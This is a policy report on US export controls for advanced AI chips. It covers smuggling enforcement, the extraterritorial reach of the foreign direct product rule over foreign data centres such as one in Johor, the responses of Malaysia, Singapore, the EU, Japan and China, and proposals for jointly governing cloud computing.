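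Foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports to an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied building any. The bill would locate chips but not disable them. Foster wants to go further next year by proposing that each advanced chip verify a licence before it can run. A hacker or hostile government that gained control of such a system could shut down the chips used by hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers.

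### Rewards and liability

Smuggling on Company-1's scale needs many participants, and any of them could report the others. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected in large export cases. American securities regulators already run a similar programme.

Rewards would cost taxpayers little and give BIS evidence of knowledge, the hardest element to prove. They would work best against companies that can pay a fine, since the reward is a share of it. A warehouse worker in Bangkok who reports an insolvent front company might risk his job, or worse, and receive nothing.

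Another approach would make the chip designer or server maker pay whenever its products turn up with a forbidden user. BIS can already fine a company for a violation without proving knowledge, but a maker that lawfully sells to a distributor does not commit a violation merely because the distributor later sends the goods to China. FDD presents the smuggling cases as evidence that industry cannot police itself. The Super Micro indictment supports that argument because the man accused of defeating the company's checks sat on its board.

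Strict liability would give the maker a financial reason to look for smuggling that currently earns it revenue. It would also punish companies for frauds that deceived them, and a cautious maker would probably stop selling to small firms and whole countries. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, was narrower and would have required exporters to tell BIS promptly when they had credible information that someone had moved a chip or tampered with its security.

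### Whether wider duties have reduced smuggling

No published study measures this. Rising numbers of prosecutions could mean that enforcement has improved, that smuggling has grown, or both.

The cases suggest that checks stop some buyers. Nvidia told the trade magazine CRN that the people charged over the Thai company names "failed to clear our diligence process" and received no chips from the company (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but prosecutors also did not claim, when they described the order, that all the servers reached China. Checks did much less against the alleged Super Micro scheme, which had help from inside the company and lasted more than a year.

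The National Law Review points out that Chinese companies had less reason to pay smugglers for the best chips while they could rent them in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule restricts those rentals, and Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China. Both changes could increase demand for smuggled servers and raise their price in Shenzhen, just as the new licence makes it harder to get them there.

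## Can one country's controls bind companies in another?

Many of the companies that now need an American licence have no American owners, staff or offices. A government can normally enforce its laws only on its own territory and against its own people. American export rules reach further because they attach to the goods, so a company in Johor that holds a controlled chip has duties under the EAR. China has written similar rules for its own exports. Whether such rules change what a foreign company does depends mostly on whether it still needs something from the country that wrote them.

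### How American rules follow an item abroad

An item made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so reexporting it or transferring it within a foreign country can still need a licence years later. Some products made entirely abroad are also subject to the EAR.

The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to some foreign-made products because of their American components. Some components bring a product under the EAR in any quantity. Others do so only above a "de minimis" share of the product's value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for destinations such as Iran and North Korea. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination count towards the share. If a Taiwanese factory builds a machine worth $300,000 with $60,000 of such parts, the share is 20 per cent and the machine usually falls outside the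 EAR. With $90,000 of such parts, the share is 30 per cent and the machine falls inside.

That test would miss many AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan even when Nvidia designed them in California. The foreign direct product rule covers these chips. It applies to a foreign-made item that is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. According to WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, the version for advanced chips covers chips and computers above certain performance levels. Nearly every chip this powerful qualifies, because advanced chip factories everywhere use American machines or design software.

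BIS made the foreign direct product rule a major tool in 2020, when it barred foreign foundries from using American equipment to make Huawei's chips without a licence. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the foreign direct product rule* reports that BIS announced versions for Russia and Belarus in February 2022, less than 24 hours after Russia invaded Ukraine. Later that year, BIS used a rule modelled on the Huawei version against Chinese organisations working on advanced computing.

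Each version of the foreign direct product rule covers a particular combination of American input, foreign product, and destination or user, according to the table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024). The version for goods controlled on national security grounds applies only to shipments to listed countries. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide, and National Law Review reports that BIS kept it in November 2026. A chip covered by the worldwide version stays subject to the Export Administration Regulations even after someone builds it into a foreign server.

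An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export control rules on foreign made goods to be amended* points out. For example, an H100 made in Taiwan ordinarily needs no licence if it is going to a Swedish carmaker for its own use in Stockholm.

### A data centre in Johor

Suppose a company in Johor has only Malaysian owners and staff. In 2025 it bought 2,000 H100s, built into servers, from a Taiwanese manufacturer, and it has never dealt with an American firm. In January 2027 it agrees to rent 1,000 of the chips to an AI developer in Hangzhou.

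The chips are subject to the EAR because TSMC made them with American technology. The rental would give a covered company about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the 12 million threshold. Under the data-centre control, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The Johor company therefore needs an American licence to rent out its own machines in Malaysia to a customer who pays in yuan. If it buys more chips, even for a Malaysian bank, the seller also needs a licence under the five-country rule.

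The US-person rule does not cover Malaysians, so the company could send its Malaysian engineers to Hangzhou to advise on a commercial training run without BIS's permission, as long as they took no controlled technology with them.

If the company rents out the chips without a licence, BIS can fine it more than $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Prosecutors can seek prison terms of up to 20 years. But a fine is hard to collect from a company with no American assets. Extradition treaties normally require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and Malaysia has no law against renting computers to a Chinese company.

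BIS has more power over the company's next purchase. In April 2018 it cut ZTE off from American exports because the Chinese telecoms equipment maker had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American parts and within weeks said its main operations had stopped. By June it had agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board.

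Such an order would affect a data centre more slowly than a manufacturer, because its installed chips would keep working. It would lose access to spare parts, proprietary software and the next generation of processors. An operator that plans to run its current machines until they wear out might accept that, but one that needs loans to expand probably could not, since few banks would lend to a data centre that cannot buy chips.

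### Pressure on host governments

The United States can also put pressure on the operator's government. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Commerce would watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and consider four kinds of response:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips sent there;
- a lower status in the American export control system, which could cost its companies licence exceptions;
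- Entity List entries and temporary export bans for the foreign persons involved.

Only the last of these targets whoever broke the rule. Import restrictions, for example, could hurt a Malaysian furniture maker because of what a data centre in Johor did. The summary does not define when a government "tolerates" evasion, so governments cannot be sure how much enforcement would satisfy Washington. BIS may have left this undefined on purpose, since a vague threat can prompt more effort than a clear minimum.

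### How Malaysia and Singapore answered

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg on 25 November, "We will comply", in an interview carried in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters that whoever wants American chips must follow American rules, saying "whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip". He promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He also wanted the Americans to check buyers themselves and tell Malaysia who was bringing chips in.

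Malaysia went further than American law required when the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. BIS's published view is that an Entity List entry does not stop anyone from renting server space to the listed company. Malaysia's trade ministry nevertheless had operators told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Malaysia thus extended an American restriction on items to services, within days and without a new treaty. It also disputed part of the list, saying that only two of the three companies described as Malaysian were in fact Malaysian.

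Malaysian law only partly supports this effort. Since July 2025, exporting American AI chips from Malaysia has required a permit, but importing them requires no licence. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that operators also do not have to disclose who uses their machines. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures could reveal a warehouse of dummy servers, which draw no power, but not who was renting real ones.

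Malaysia has money at stake with both the United States and China. Data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor overall, with about RM60 billion, followed by China with about RM38 billion. People in the industry estimate that half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The Malaysian bank CIMB calculated that the American curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027 in its worst case, with six months of disruption and a quarter of ongoing construction postponed. The economy as a whole looks able to bear that loss, though Johor may not be.

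Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but acts against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that he also offered to help with American checks on companies there. He was less worried about trade that is only recorded there. Nvidia had attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, which used only about 1 per cent of the chips.

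Cooperation of this kind requires Washington to share its suspicions about companies. Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in the 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Johari had said two days earlier that Malaysia was not investigating Megaspeed's local arm because it had no credible evidence or formal foreign request.

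### What European and Japanese rules bind

The EU has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Regulation 2021/821 covers exports from the EU, brokering, and technical assistance. Once a server has lawfully reached Vietnam, the buyer generally does not need a European licence to resell it. The authorities can demand an end-use certificate or attach conditions to the exporter's licence, but if those terms are broken, they can act mainly against the exporter.

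In November 2025 the EU moved its common control list closer to the American one by adding some advanced computing circuits, chipmaking equipment and quantum technology. The EU's export control regulation also covers software and technology that someone in the EU makes available electronically to a person outside it, but it does not specifically require a licence for renting out processors. It restricts some private customers based on how they will use a product. An exporter who knows that an unlisted surveillance product is meant for internal repression must notify the authorities, whoever the buyer is.

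The EU's sanctions on Russia reach further abroad than its other controls. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain goods have had to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most non-EU countries. The foreign buyer is bound by the contract, and the European seller risks penalties at home if it ignores a breach. The same technique would suit cloud services, because a European provider already has a contract with each customer.

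The UK's system resembles the EU's. Britain added national controls on some semiconductor and quantum technology in April 2024, and these also apply mainly to exports and transfers by people in the UK or British nationals elsewhere.

The Netherlands and Japan matter because of their chipmaking machines. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Two months later, the Dutch government began requiring them for some of ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. Neither government copied the American headquarters test, but Japan's controls on know-how do consider whose interests a person serves. Since May 2022, a Japanese university has needed a licence to teach controlled technology to a resident, even a Japanese citizen, who works under a foreign government's direction or receives substantial money from it.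 This fits the danger better than the American rule on foreign staff, which is based on nationality, but it requires universities to find out who pays their researchers.

Foreign rules can affect a company through its owners, as happened to the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. BIS had listed its Chinese owner, Wingtech, so the Affiliates Rule would have covered Nexperia too. On 30 September the Dutch government took power over Nexperia's decisions, citing poor governance. Court papers later revealed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to be exempted. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of simple chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November.

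### China's own reach

Beijing calls the American approach "long-arm jurisdiction". A Foreign Ministry spokesman used the phrase again for the November 2026 rule, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. But China's Commerce Ministry had already adopted much the same method in its rare-earth rules of 9 October 2025, which required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before sending certain products from one foreign country to another.

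| Link to the regulating country | American rules | China's rules of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Its materials in a foreign product | Generally above 25 per cent of the value | From 0.1 per cent of the value |
| Its technology behind a foreign product | Advanced chips made with American technology or equipment | Rare-earth goods made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet technology |
| Ownership by a listed company | At least 50 per cent, under the suspended Affiliates Rule | At least 50 per cent |
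| Help from its nationals abroad | US persons supporting weapons or military-intelligence work | Chinese citizens and companies supporting foreign rare-earth production |

The Chinese rules also required officials to review case by case any application for research on AI with potential military uses, or for making the most advanced chips. An American laboratory could have needed Beijing's consent for the magnets in its equipment, depending on its research.

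China suspended these rules under the truce before the provisions on foreign-made products took effect. Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* reports that the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, the day the Affiliates Rule is due to return. China's separate suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. After BIS issued the remote-access rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

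China has applied its authority to people and technology as well as minerals. A team in China built the AI agent Manus, and its company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry opened a review under its rules on export control, technology exports and foreign investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two founders from leaving China. In April, the state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

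A company run from Singapore with no Chinese parent would no longer have counted as Chinese under the American tests. Beijing instead based its decision on where the team and its technology came from. It used its power to review foreign investment, so it did not need to show that anyone had exported a listed technology. Its power over the founders also mattered more than any claim over Meta. An American buyer of a start-up with Chinese engineers now has to consider Chinese law, wherever the start-up is registered.

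### Between two duties

Some governments forbid companies to obey certain foreign rules. The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran unless the Commission authorises it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Iranian bank's case against Telekom Deutschland, that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying a listed American law, it must prove that it had another motive. The statute does not list the American AI chip controls, so a Dutch data centre that refuses a Chinese customer to comply with them does not violate the statute.

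China's 2021 blocking rules can cover export controls. They let the Commerce Ministry forbid compliance with a foreign law that it judges to be wrongly applied outside its home country. A Chinese company that loses business because someone obeyed the foreign law can then sue for damages. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law gives companies a similar claim.

American and Chinese rules conflicted in May 2025, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. Beijing responded that anyone who implemented or helped implement the American measure could be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A company in Kuala Lumpur with Ascend chips and an office in Shanghai could face American penalties for using the chips, or a lawsuit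 in China for refusing to use them.

The Johor operator has the same problem if it already has a Chinese tenant on a multi-year contract. It may lose its supply of American chips if it continues without a licence, but the tenant can sue if it ends the contract. A clause that excuses either party when a licence is refused would protect it in many courts, but perhaps not in a Chinese one. An operator can largely ignore a Chinese judgment if it has no assets in China, just as it can ignore BIS if it needs no more American chips.

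The Ascend dispute also shows how far American rules extend to providers that buy no American chips. The foreign direct product rule can legally cover a Chinese chip, but in practice BIS has little leverage over an operator that buys everything from Huawei, because a ban on American supplies would not affect it. Malaysia came close to testing this in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later.

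### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Companies would face fewer conflicting rules if governments wrote them together. The main forum for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on common control lists. Each member puts the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The Arrangement is not a treaty and does not itself bind companies.

Members must also agree unanimously, and Russia is a member. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the others have increasingly added new items to their own national lists, as the EU did for advanced computing circuits. China is not a member, nor are any of the five countries that now need American licences for chips. The lists describe goods, software and technology, so even a fully agreed list would not cover rented computing power unless members accepted that services belong on it.

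### Joint rules for cloud providers

The United States has tried one form of shared control. From September 2024, BIS could approve individual foreign data centres, by name and location, to receive chips without separate licences. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded* explains that the programme could include assurances from the host government and that government's agreement to on-site reviews. This gave operators a reason to accept inspections and host governments a part in them, but the United States alone decided who qualified. The November 2026 rule abolished the programme.

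A second proposal is for common customer checks. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 that large cloud providers should identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, as banks identify account holders. Banking also shows how such checks could spread without a binding treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering, has its members review one another, and lists countries that fall short. Banks treat listed countries with caution, so governments change their laws to get off the list. A similar body for cloud providers could cover all chips, including Huawei's, and would leave enforcement to local police and regulators, who, unlike BIS, can enter a building in Johor.

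A third possibility is mutual exemption. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries that had comparable controls or were expected to adopt them. BIS could do the same for data centres in countries that require their own licences and customer checks. Under the November rule, BIS already considers how well a country's export controls work when it reviews a licence application, but good controls don't remove the need for a licence.

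Unilateral rules work quickly. Within days of the American listing, Malaysia told its data centres to avoid seven companies, whereas the Financial Action Task Force took decades to build its influence. Washington also does not have to negotiate the definition of a covered company with governments that would never accept one based on Chinese ownership.

The drawbacks of controlling foreign companies through American chips appear later. Tan warns that Southeast Asian countries that turned away from those chips might also abandon American technical standards. The region's market for leased data centre space may grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. A rule that relies only on the supply of American chips will become less effective there as Chinese factories catch up, while a Malaysian law on customer checks would apply whichever chips an operator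 bought.

Mutual exemption seems the most promising of the three, because Washington could offer it without waiting for every other government, and each country could decide whether to accept. But partners would need to trust the offer, and in less than two years BIS has announced a worldwide licensing system, declined to enforce it and replaced it with another. Malaysia would also have to restrict the customers who, on the industry's estimate, fill half its data centres, so it would probably accept only if unhindered access to American chips were worth more to it than their business.
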